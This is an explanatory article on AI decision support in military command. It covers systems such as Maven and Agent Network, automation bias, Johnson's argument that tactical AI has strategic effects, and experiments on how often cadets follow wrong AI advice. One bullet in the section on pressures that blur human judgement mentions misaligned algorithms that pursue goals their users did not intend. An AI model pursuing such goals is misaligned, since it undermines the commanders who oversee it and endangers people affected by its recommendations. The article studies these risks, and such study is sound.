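# Human-machine teaming in military command: automation bias, organisational friction and unintended strategic consequences

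## What does human-machine teaming in military command consist of?

In human-machine teaming in military command, people and software share the work of making a decision, and a person keeps formal authority over it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to merge sensor data, draft intelligence reports, nominate targets and propose plans, in both small units and theatre headquarters. In October 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of US Army Cyber Command, used the phrase to describe software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) working beside his human network specialists. His command considers for each task whether an agent may do it alone or a person should check it, and for now a person stays in the loop on all of them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

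Most of the tools used in human-machine teaming are AI decision support systems, which sort information, make predictions or give recommendations, and leave a person to accept or reject the output. The worry is that people and organisations that rely on them may cause strategic effects nobody wanted, even when a human approves every order.

### The chain of command and the levels of war

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, with the staff and systems that support it. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* compares it to an orchestra, where the conductor sets the tempo and style, the players produce the notes, and the conductor decides how much freedom to give them. In the United States, the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, senior officers who are each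 responsible for a region such as the Middle East or a function such as transport. Below them are the headquarters of large formations, then brigades and squadrons, then the crew or platoon that carries out the order. Reports travel up the same chain.

Orders vary in how much freedom they leave subordinates. Under mission command, which many Western armies teach, senior officers state the aim and their subordinates choose how to achieve it. Commander latitude is a broader term for a commander's freedom, in authority and in practice, to depart from a plan, an order or a machine's recommendation. An officer may have full authority to overrule the software but be unable to use it because there is no time.

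Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern single engagements, operational decisions concern campaigns, and strategic decisions concern national aims and relations between states. In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, destroying one missile launcher was a tactical matter, and the sequence of strikes over several weeks was an operational one. The strategic choices were whether to fight Iran and on what terms to stop.

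### From raw data to an order

Military command involves five kinds of work: collecting information, analysing it, framing options, approving one and acting on it. (John Boyd's OODA loop, a well-known alternative, has four repeated steps: observation, orientation, decision and action.) Commanders divide this work among a staff because no one person could do it all, and AI tools now do parts of what the staff did. The fullest public account of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that makes the software, so it is a better guide to what the product can do than to how a headquarters uses it under pressure.

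Collection comes first. Drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and written reports supply far more material than people can look at. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of the company's imagery. At this stage, software combines feeds with incompatible formats on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to its version of Maven, according to Manson. People still decide where to send the drones and what to look for.

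In analysis, image-recognition models search the video and put a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, can find patterns over time across thousands of detections. The staff themselves produce the running estimate, a constantly updated judgement of the situation from one section's point of view, such as intelligence or supply. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a US site for defence commentary, commanders often leave briefings without what they need because staffs give them raw data instead of conclusions.

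In a strike, the options are the aircraft or other weapons within reach. The software proposes and ranks them, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In a larger headquarters, the options are courses of action, meaning alternative plans for a whole operation. Language models can draft these too, which shifts the officer's job from writing the plan to questioning it. According to War on the Rocks, experienced operators in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the machine's plans unworkable.

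The commander approves the action or delegates approval to another officer. People still judge how much risk to accept and how much harm or loss an action justifies. The software has no formal role in this step, but it has already determined much of what the commander sees on the screen.

In the US demonstrations, a user who has chosen a weapon can order the strike from the same interface and then watch its effects through the sensor feeds, which supply the next round of data. Whether a given user may order a strike depends on the command's rules about who can approve one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems to reach this stage.

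### Decision support, autonomous weapons and errors of trust

An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition of a decision support system in which the system may suggest solutions and a human expert accepts or rejects them. The two differ in who makes the final decision. Project Ploughshares questions how much control that decision gives a person, since a tool that narrows the options or ranks the targets can shape the choice while leaving the person nominally in charge.

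Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong automated advice, as when software draws a yellow box around a school bus and an analyst confirms it as a missile launcher. It also produces errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation raised no alert, as when an analyst never looks at a stretch of road because no box appeared there. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right or known to be reliable. Kahn and colleagues treat aversion as a separate trait from bias, since a person without automation bias does not necessarily distrust machines.

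Organisational friction is the delay, distortion and conflict that procedures, rivalries and imperfect information cause when an organisation tries to carry out its plans. The Pentagon's long effort to connect every service's sensors, weapons and commanders in one network is an ordinary example. In April 2025, according to CSIS, US government auditors found that the services were duplicating one another's work and that restrictive data rules were hindering the effort.

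### The systems in use in late 2026

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Strictly, "Maven" is the whole programme, including its target-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the platform people log in to. By March 2026 every US combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

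Maven now has users at all three levels. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the platform gives one shared view to operators in forward positions, the country's most senior military officer and the president, though he is an official describing his own programme. The evidence is firmer for the lower end. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence has let Marines at any echelon obtain accounts since October 2026, whereas previously only certain commands had access, and only over a secret network. The Marines have also replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application, so the tool is used for routine reporting up the chain as well as for targeting.

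The user counts all come from interested parties and agree only roughly, but they show clearly enough that use is growing. Stanley's figure in May was "over 50 thousand". CSIS arrived at roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that use had risen from about 50,000 people in January to more than 100,000. In the US Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the official in charge of the Army's training plan for Maven argued that such fast fielding called for equally fast instruction. Senior instructors were to develop a standard eight-hour training package for operators.

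The number of user accounts is also a weak measure of how far a headquarters depends on the software. Stanley's office counts Maven as a replacement for "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). But unnamed sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the department had disclosed very little to show the system moving beyond fragmented deployments. A Pentagon official would not say directly whether all the combatant commands could access the latest version. Claims about how much faster or better Maven makes targeting also come largely from the Pentagon and Palantir.

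NATO bought Maven in 2025 for its supreme headquarters in Europe, which works at the operational and strategic levels, and has since declared the system fully operational. Germany and France have not introduced it into their own forces, amid worries about dependence on an American company, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. A vice-president of Palantir, which sells Maven, claimed in reply that customers have full control and that nobody can switch the system off from outside.

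GenAI.mil is a portal through which Pentagon employees use commercial chatbots. The department announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilians and contractors, first with Google's Gemini and since 31 August 2026 with ChatGPT and Grok as well. The platform is for sensitive but unclassified data, and officials intend its ChatGPT version for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). It is not specific to any level of war, and its place is in the staff office, where people draft the papers that commanders later read. In May, Stanley reported 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents that staff had deployed through the portal, some of which gave guidance on the law of armed conflict. By September, a senior official claimed more than 2 million users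 in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, under its January 2026 AI strategy, to bring such agents into operational planning and targeting. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, which places it at the theatre level, and Palantir and a smaller firm called Lumbra are key contractors. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials at the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) promise that agents will scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. They add that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that it will first be used for military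 decision-making and predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, says the network is intended to cover everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

These are a ministry's statements about a programme at its launch, and supervision on that scale may prove hard. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme expected it to be nearly impossible to govern all of the many agents that offices across the department were starting to build.

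Less public documentation is available on systems outside the United States. Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map on which front-line units and the headquarters above them mark and track enemy positions. Kahn and colleagues list Delta and two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva, among tools that consolidate sensor data, let users query it and offer algorithmic recommendations. Their description relies partly on Ukraine's defence ministry, so it warrants some caution, especially about the recommendations.

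Russia's Svod Tactical Situational Awareness Complex (Svod) appears to do similar work for commanders and forward units, combining drone, sensor and reconnaissance reports into one picture. Project Ploughshares, relying on other analysts, describes its introduction as "reported". On this account, Russia introduced Svod partly because its officers could not decide fast enough in individual engagements, which makes it chiefly a tactical aid. The analyst Kateryna Bondar considers it less centralised than some networks that Western countries have tried to build.

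The evidence on China is mostly about intentions. Kahn and colleagues count China among the powers experimenting with decision support in their command structures. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents present such systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. These documents show what the military wants to buy, but not which headquarters have the software or at what level they use it.

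### Four outcomes under examination

The broadest outcome at issue is the unintended effect, a consequence for a war or for relations between states that nobody in the chain of command chose. Examples would be a mistaken strike that draws a third country into the fighting, or a campaign that destroys every target on its list but leaves the political aim further from being achieved.

Strategic surprise is an event of national consequence that leaders did not expect, whether it results from an enemy's actions or their own. A tool could contribute to it by missing the signs of an attack, or by giving leaders a picture so tidy that they stop looking for other signs.

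Human-machine teaming can also fall short of expectations without causing a catastrophe. A headquarters may buy software to gain speed, accuracy or a smaller staff, then find that the gain holds only in exercises with clean data, or that checking the output takes up the time saved.

Finally, there is pressure to move first. First-mover advantage is the gain expected from acting before a rival. The term covers two different acts: adopting a technology early, for fear that the rival will have it sooner, and striking early in a crisis, when a state fears that the rival's faster targeting will destroy its means of striking back.

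## Why would an aid to tactical decisions have strategic effects?

One intuitive safeguard for military AI is to let it help with small decisions, such as which missile launcher to strike first, and keep it away from large ones, such as whether to go to war. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argued that this would not work. Johnson, who was then a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, runs the steps of his argument together, but they go roughly like this:

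1. War is non-linear, so a small action can have very large effects that nobody could have calculated beforehand.
2. People cope with this through what John Boyd called orientation, the background of culture, experience and purpose that gives facts their meaning. Software that finds patterns in data lacks it.
3. In a working headquarters, the line between the machine's predictions and the human's judgements blurs, so people stop supplying the context that the machine lacks.
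4. Confining the software to tactical tasks therefore does not confine its effects, and human involvement matters more at every level of command.

### Small causes in war

In a linear system, outputs are proportional to inputs and the whole equals the sum of its parts. Neither is true of non-linear systems. Johnson gives the example of two medical treatments that together can have far more than double the effect of one. In war, non-linearity comes mainly from the enemy. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz observed that force in war acts on an opponent who reacts, so the result depends on the wills of both sides. Johnson also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that governments read each other's intentions into minor events, so even a low-intensity dispute can have strategic consequences.

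Few theorists of war would dispute this, but armed forces have often acted as if it were false. According to a critique from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), armies and other organisations have tended since the 1950s to manage complexity through data processing and general laws. The critique objects to the idea that war is entirely calculable.

Johnson overstates what follows from non-linearity when he writes that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects", since most strikes in a long campaign change nothing at the national level. Non-linearity supports a weaker claim, that a few tactical decisions will have strategic effects and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. That is enough for his purpose, because a rule that lets software advise only on minor targets depends on someone being able to tell which targets are minor.

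But none of this is specific to AI. A lieutenant with a paper map can also hit the wrong building and draw a third country into the fighting. The rest of the argument depends on whether software makes such outcomes more likely or harder to stop.

### Boyd's loop and its critics

Boyd was a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. In the simple version of his OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the pilot who completes the steps faster wins, because the opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Johnson finds this emphasis on speed in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its forces, which aims for a decision cycle faster than the adversary's. He thinks this emphasis misses most of what Boyd meant.

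Boyd presented the full loop in a 1995 briefing, with orientation as its largest part. Orientation contains cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis of all these. It shapes the other three steps because people's expectations govern what they look for and much of what they do without deliberating. The results then change their orientation. Suppose that two officers see the same unidentified aircraft on a radar screen, but only one knows that an airliner flies that route every evening and that the two governments opened talks this morning. The officers will understand the same data differently.

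Boyd also wrote that loops run more slowly at higher levels of an organisation, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones or the whole loses coherence. Johnson quotes the passage only in passing, but it suggests how a tactical aid could have strategic effects. If software speeds up the targeting cell but not the cabinet, the cell can work through its target list before ministers have reconsidered the list's purpose.

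Johnson cites James Hasik and Jim Storr, who argue that Boyd's OODA loop is of little use outside tactical settings such as air-to-air combat, for example in managing a civil war, an insurgency or a nuclear crisis. Others call it vague, unoriginal and pseudoscientific, since Boyd borrowed freely from thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and evolutionary theory. It also falls short of the usual standards of social science because it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

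Johnson sides with Boyd's defenders, such as Frans Osinga, who reply that the critics have misread Boyd. They see the loop as a helpful analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt, which Boyd never intended as a tested model. That is a fair defence of Boyd, but an analogy that no test can refute can't give much support to Johnson's claim about what software can't do. Orientation covers so much, from genes to the latest news, that no experiment could establish whether a given program has it.

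### Prediction and judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War*, by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020), draws a similar distinction in terms that are easier to test. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available information, which includes classifying an image or translating a sentence as well as forecasting. Judgement means specifying how much each possible outcome is worth. In an example from Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Similarly, software can estimate the chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but the estimate does not determine how much risk to bystanders is acceptable in destroying it.

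From this they draw an economic conclusion. When a good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, so cheap bread expands the market for butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheap, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement. War tends to be short of both. The 2020 paper sorts military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Automation has the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
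| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming works best (intelligence and planning) | Humans have the advantage (strategy and command) |

A supply depot has years of records and an agreed goal, so software can do much of the work. In the targeting case the goal is just as clear, but the data are poor, so a system may select the wrong people as targets. Intelligence staffs have more reports than they can read and don't agree on what the reports mean, so people have to guide and audit the software closely. Strategists usually lack both good data and settled aims.

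The grid sorts tasks by data and judgement, not by level of war. A tactical task can fall into any of the four cells, and the paper's example of dangerous automation, a weapon firing on civilians or friendly troops, is tactical. A rule that permits AI for tactical work and forbids it for strategic work therefore uses the wrong criterion. Tasks can also change cells during a war. When the mission or the surroundings change, plentiful data may no longer be relevant, and someone has to recognise that this has happened.

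Goldfarb and Lindsay also describe how the enemy's response can produce strategic effects. If one side's software becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. The opponent may poison the data, or attack the judgement that guides the software by spreading disinformation or dividing an alliance. They expect such wars to be longer, less decisive and more controversial. The later and better-known version of their argument, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), likewise predicts uncertainty, organisational friction and chronic controversy.

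Johnson cites the 2022 article and shares its conclusion that AI makes people more important in war. Johnson worries that software will leave less time for decisions and set off accidental escalation, whereas the 2020 paper questions whether AI will speed up combat and make inadvertent escalation more likely.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also disagree with Johnson about Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. They equate "orient" with prediction, which machine learning does well, and place judgement under "decide". Johnson thinks machines lack orientation. The dispute is largely about terminology, since his "orientation" includes some of what they call prediction and some of what they call judgement. Still, it supports the complaint that the loop is vague, because the same four words can be used to support opposite claims about which part of a decision a machine can do.

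### How the line blurs

Johnson accepts that armed forces could try to keep a boundary between software that analyses and people who decide. They could do it through recruitment, wargames and training. He lists four kinds of pressure that he expects to wear the boundary away:

- cognitive pressures, namely automation bias, the habit of offloading mental work onto a machine, and the tendency to treat software as if it were a person
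- organisational pressures, namely politicised intelligence, bureaucratic inertia and unstable relations between civilian leaders and the military
- geopolitical pressures, namely the wish to move first and the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures alarm another
- divergent attitudes among allies and adversaries to military ethics, risk, deterrence and escalation, to which Johnson adds misaligned algorithms, meaning software that pursues goals its users did not intend

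Only the cognitive pressures explain the blurring directly, because a tired officer who trusts the ranking stops asking what it leaves out. The other pressures explain why armed forces might adopt software in a hurry or quarrel over its output, but Johnson does not trace how a pressure such as bureaucratic inertia would shift a judgement from a person to a machine. He himself calls this part of the case a "slippery slope argument".

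He makes a better point elsewhere in the article. Like Project Ploughshares, he notes that software shapes a choice by selecting what people see, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. For example, a rule that cuts a list of targets to ten already contains a judgement about which targets people should see.

Johnson also describes a NATO project with a team at Johns Hopkins University to build a "digital triage assistant", which would help decide which casualties get care first. A single priority score would combine a prediction of the patient's chance of survival with a judgement about whether a wounded civilian should wait behind a wounded soldier, and a medic under fire would have no easy way to separate the two. Johnson asks whether soldiers would defer to the score even when the facts in front of them contradicted it.

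Others have since described the same process. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political choices built into a system's design, where commanders cannot see them. They argue that AI changes the conditions in which officers develop judgement, so the loss would build up over whole careers.

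Scale is a stronger reason to expect strategic effects from tactical software. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that once people can specify a judgement in advance, they can apply it to a great many situations. An officer who sets the acceptable risk too high does damage in the engagements he controls, but if a developer or a headquarters builds the same mistake into shared software, it recurs in every engagement where people use that setting, and the tactical error becomes almost a policy. This effect is specific to software, or at least to rules that many units apply mechanically, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what machines can understand.

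### What general-purpose models change

Johnson limited his claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces. His conclusion is about "static, pre-defined, and isolated" algorithms. That description was reasonably accurate for most military AI in 2022, but it is less accurate for the language models and agents now entering headquarters.

"Isolated" has become the least accurate of these terms, because an officer can give a language model the commander's intent, the rules of engagement, an ally's objections and last week's reports, and ask for a revised plan. "Pre-defined" is also less accurate than it was, because users can set such a model tasks that its developers never listed. "Static" is still partly true. A model's internal settings usually stay fixed between updates, but it can work from new documents, and Pentagon officials promise agents that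 scan intelligence systems continuously.

Johnson also contrasted human abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, with machines that only extend patterns. Language models can now propose several explanations for a set of reports and argue for one of them, but it is less clear how well they do this when an enemy has planted some of the reports. Boyd's idea of orientation also includes knowledge that is never written down, such as a commander's sense of which subordinate exaggerates.

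In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Lindsay argued that generative AI still works by statistical prediction, so it automates only part of a decision and leaves judgement to people. But "prediction" describes how a model produces text and doesn't limit what the text is about. Suppose a model predicts what an experienced general would write about acceptable losses, and tired staff paste the paragraph into the plan. The paragraph then steers the plan, even though the model has no stake in those losses and nobody can hold it responsible for them, which matters for the legitimacy of the decision.

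Lindsay's more detailed test holds up better. He checks war against eight conditions that, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, make a task suitable for machine learning. Two of the conditions matter less than they did. One is that the task should not require long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense and varied background knowledge, but general-purpose models have made real progress in such reasoning. The other is that nobody should need a detailed explanation of the decision. Models now supply explanations on request, though a plausible explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

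Machine learning also works best with large sets of relevant examples, clear feedback on success, and a problem that does not change quickly, and war makes these conditions hard to meet. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and their aims shift as they go on. Lindsay points out that if AI does speed up war, the problem will change faster and what the software learned will go out of date sooner. War seems to meet one other condition, tolerance for error, more easily because armies accept that some bombs miss, but nuclear operations and hostage rescues are exceptions.

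The computer scientist David Parnas raised an older objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from an advisory panel on the computing for President Reagan's planned missile shield. He argued that the software had to work the first time it was used in a real attack, against an enemy who could change his weapons that day, and that no test could reproduce those conditions. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. A language model advising in a nuclear crisis would have the same problem. Johnson makes the related point that a model has to rely on simulations because there are no records of nuclear wars to learn from.

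General-purpose models therefore weaken the claim that software lacks context, but they also make it more likely that the distinction between prediction and judgement will become unclear. An analyst who sees a yellow box on a video feed knows that someone still has to decide what to do about it. A fluent plan that already discusses the allies, the law and the risk of escalation gives its reader less reason to think that anything is missing.

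### The case for AI advice at the strategic level

Hill and Blair (2025) take the opposite view, arguing in *Alien Oracles* that advanced AI should shape decisions at the operational and strategic levels because robotic systems, cyber operations and electronic warfare are making war too fast and complex for people to coordinate unaided. Hill teaches management at the US Army War College and Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command, but both write in a personal capacity.

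They expect such systems to develop "strategic acuity", judgement well beyond human ability in some complex domains. It would come from pattern recognition across millions of wargames and sensor records, and from self-play, in which a system practises against itself and finds strategies that no human taught it. Their evidence comes mainly from games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, passed the best human level at chess, shogi and Go within hours of starting to train. In the 2016 match between AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, experts thought the program's 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

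They argue that the better such advice gets, the less commanders will understand it. A commander must then either act on a plan that makes no sense to him or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who trusts his own machine. They compare this with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when Ulysses Grant marched his army away from its supply lines to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell.

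This is a serious challenge to Johnson, because if non-linearity makes war too complex for a machine to predict, it may make war too complex for a general to predict as well. Johnson admits that human decisions in war are "far from perfect" and claims only that experience, culture, emotion and luck give people a fair chance of success. His case needs a comparison of staffs with and without AI, which he doesn't provide.

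The weak point in Hill and Blair's case is the step from games to war. Johnson cites AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II, as a success in a closed setting with fixed parameters, while Hill and Blair cite it as evidence of strategic creativity. Both descriptions are accurate, so their case depends on whether strategy in war is enough like the game. A game has fixed rules and a score, and self-play depends on both. In war the enemy may change the rules, and the government may not know what would count as winning. Lindsay argues that war also has a political function that battlefield success may not serve. Fighting shows how much each side will suffer for its aims, so a side that uses robots to spare its own people might seem not to care very much. His example is about robots rather than advice, but any system that scores plans by battlefield results would also leave out this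 political function.

Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AIs analyse the same problem, rather than relying on one. They borrow the idea from artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if independent calculations of the firing data agree within a set tolerance. The AIs' advice would reach the commander only if they agreed, and a person would examine any disagreement.

This would catch some errors, such as a fault in one system's data, but it has at least three problems:

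- Firing data have a right answer that physics determines, so agreement is good evidence of accuracy. Several systems can agree on a strategy and all be wrong.
- The systems may not be independent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared AI designs reduce the variety of thinking that helps people recognise deception and surprise.
- The most original plan is the one that the other systems are least likely to propose. It would go to human reviewers as a disagreement, and by Hill and Blair's own account those reviewers could not follow its reasoning.

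The Vicksburg comparison has a similar problem. Sherman knew Grant and had reason to trust him. Hill and Blair say trust comes from results, but a state fights so few major campaigns that there would be almost no results by which to judge a machine strategist.

### What is deduced and what is observed

Johnson calls the question a "necessary speculative endeavor" and says the aim is to deduce a hypothesis that can guide later empirical work. But his wording elsewhere can suggest more evidence than he has.

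The clearest case is his sentence saying that commanders will need latitude and flexibility to manage "unintended consequences, organizational friction, strategic surprise, and dashed expectations". He cites "Michael 2010" and "Stephen 2010", but the reference list reverses first names and surnames. The works are Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, about how military innovations spread between states, and Stephen Rosen's article on how the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment influenced American thinking about a supposed technological revolution, the "revolution in military affairs". They may well support the general point that new military methods bring surprises and disappointment, but neither is a study of commanders using AI.

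The same goes for the "recent empirical studies" that he says indicate AI systems can create new friction. He cites Horowitz's book again, along with Timothy Wolters on command aboard US Navy ships from Mobile Bay to Okinawa (1864 to 1945) and Nina Kollars on how soldiers adapted in Vietnam and Iraq. These are histories of earlier technology, so they support his claim about AI only by analogy. His claim that people under stress defer more to machines is better supported, because it rests on research into automation bias.

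Direct observation was scarce in 2022, and Kahn and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that evidence on how militaries interact with AI remains limited. An article in Military Strategy Magazine uses a fictional story to make its case about language models in a corps headquarters, and describes their true impact on human decision-making as "unexplored". Some evidence also points against Johnson. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic. Those leaders still distinguished the machine's output from their own judgement, though a simulation puts less pressure on people than a war does.

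Peter Layton's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, published by RUSI, comes closest to identifying an observed link between tactical software and strategy. Layton argues that software handles what people can count, such as destroyed vehicles and dead soldiers, but an enemy's loss of nerve is hard to count. Forces that rely on decision support may therefore change strategy without anyone choosing to, drifting from manoeuvre, which aims to break the enemy's will, towards attrition, which aims to destroy forces faster than the enemy can replace them.

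Layton offers two cases. Ukraine's Delta system came into wider use in 2023, the year the war turned static. He calls a connection "conceivable, but unprovable", and he is right, because Russian minefields and fortifications could also explain the change. In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas. Foot soldiers were easier to find than commanders and came to dominate the target lists. People reportedly often approved a recommendation after about 20 seconds. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, but the campaign was still continuing more than 14 months later.

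The Gaza case fits the theory better, but it doesn't show that the software caused the strategy. Leaders who had already chosen a campaign of attrition would also have wanted a tool that found foot soldiers quickly. Armies can make the same mistake without AI. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, whose "body count" made the number of enemy dead a measure of progress. Isolating the software's contribution would require comparing units that fought under the same orders with and without it, and Layton has no such comparison.

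## How often do soldiers follow a machine that is wrong?

In an experiment, unlike in a war, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong and count how many people follow it. In the test closest to military practice, West Point cadets switched to an AI adviser's wrong answer about one time in twelve, and civilians of similar age did so nearly one time in five. In a separate study without soldiers, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Much of the gap between these figures arises because the studies counted different things.

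### The first experiments

Research on automation bias developed around aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed wrong recommendations even when valid instruments contradicted them. On the monitoring task, they did worse than people without the computer. In 2004 M. L. Cummings examined the same bias in decision aids for time-critical tasks, including military ones.

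These studies dealt with older automation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that most experiments on automation bias used small American samples and few gave people a military task. They designed a larger experiment to fill this gap.

### A little knowledge of AI

Their survey experiment ran in 2022 and covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most rounds they answered and then received a recommendation from a "team member", which the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The software randomly chose whether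 the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

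The rise from 20% to 25% is modest, and it is a rise in reliance, which includes people who were right to switch after good advice. A more informative result compares switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of helpful switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. So people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at judging when to follow its advice.

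Little data supports the fall at the top of the scale. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. Based on the published coefficients, the 16% figure appears to be the fitted curve's value at a score of 1, a level of expertise that no participant had.

Calling all of this bias is also questionable. With no time limit and a clear picture, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser that has "undergone extensive testing and training". People who did better in practice deferred less. Those with a perfect score switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong.

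### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. In the harder rounds one of these features was hidden, so the cadets could not check the advice by eye. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser.

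| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% look low partly because of their denominators. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them.

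The adjusted figures in the last row use only the rounds with wrong advice and come from a regression that controls for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. They are the better estimate of how often people follow a machine that is wrong, but they are imprecise because there are so few cases. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

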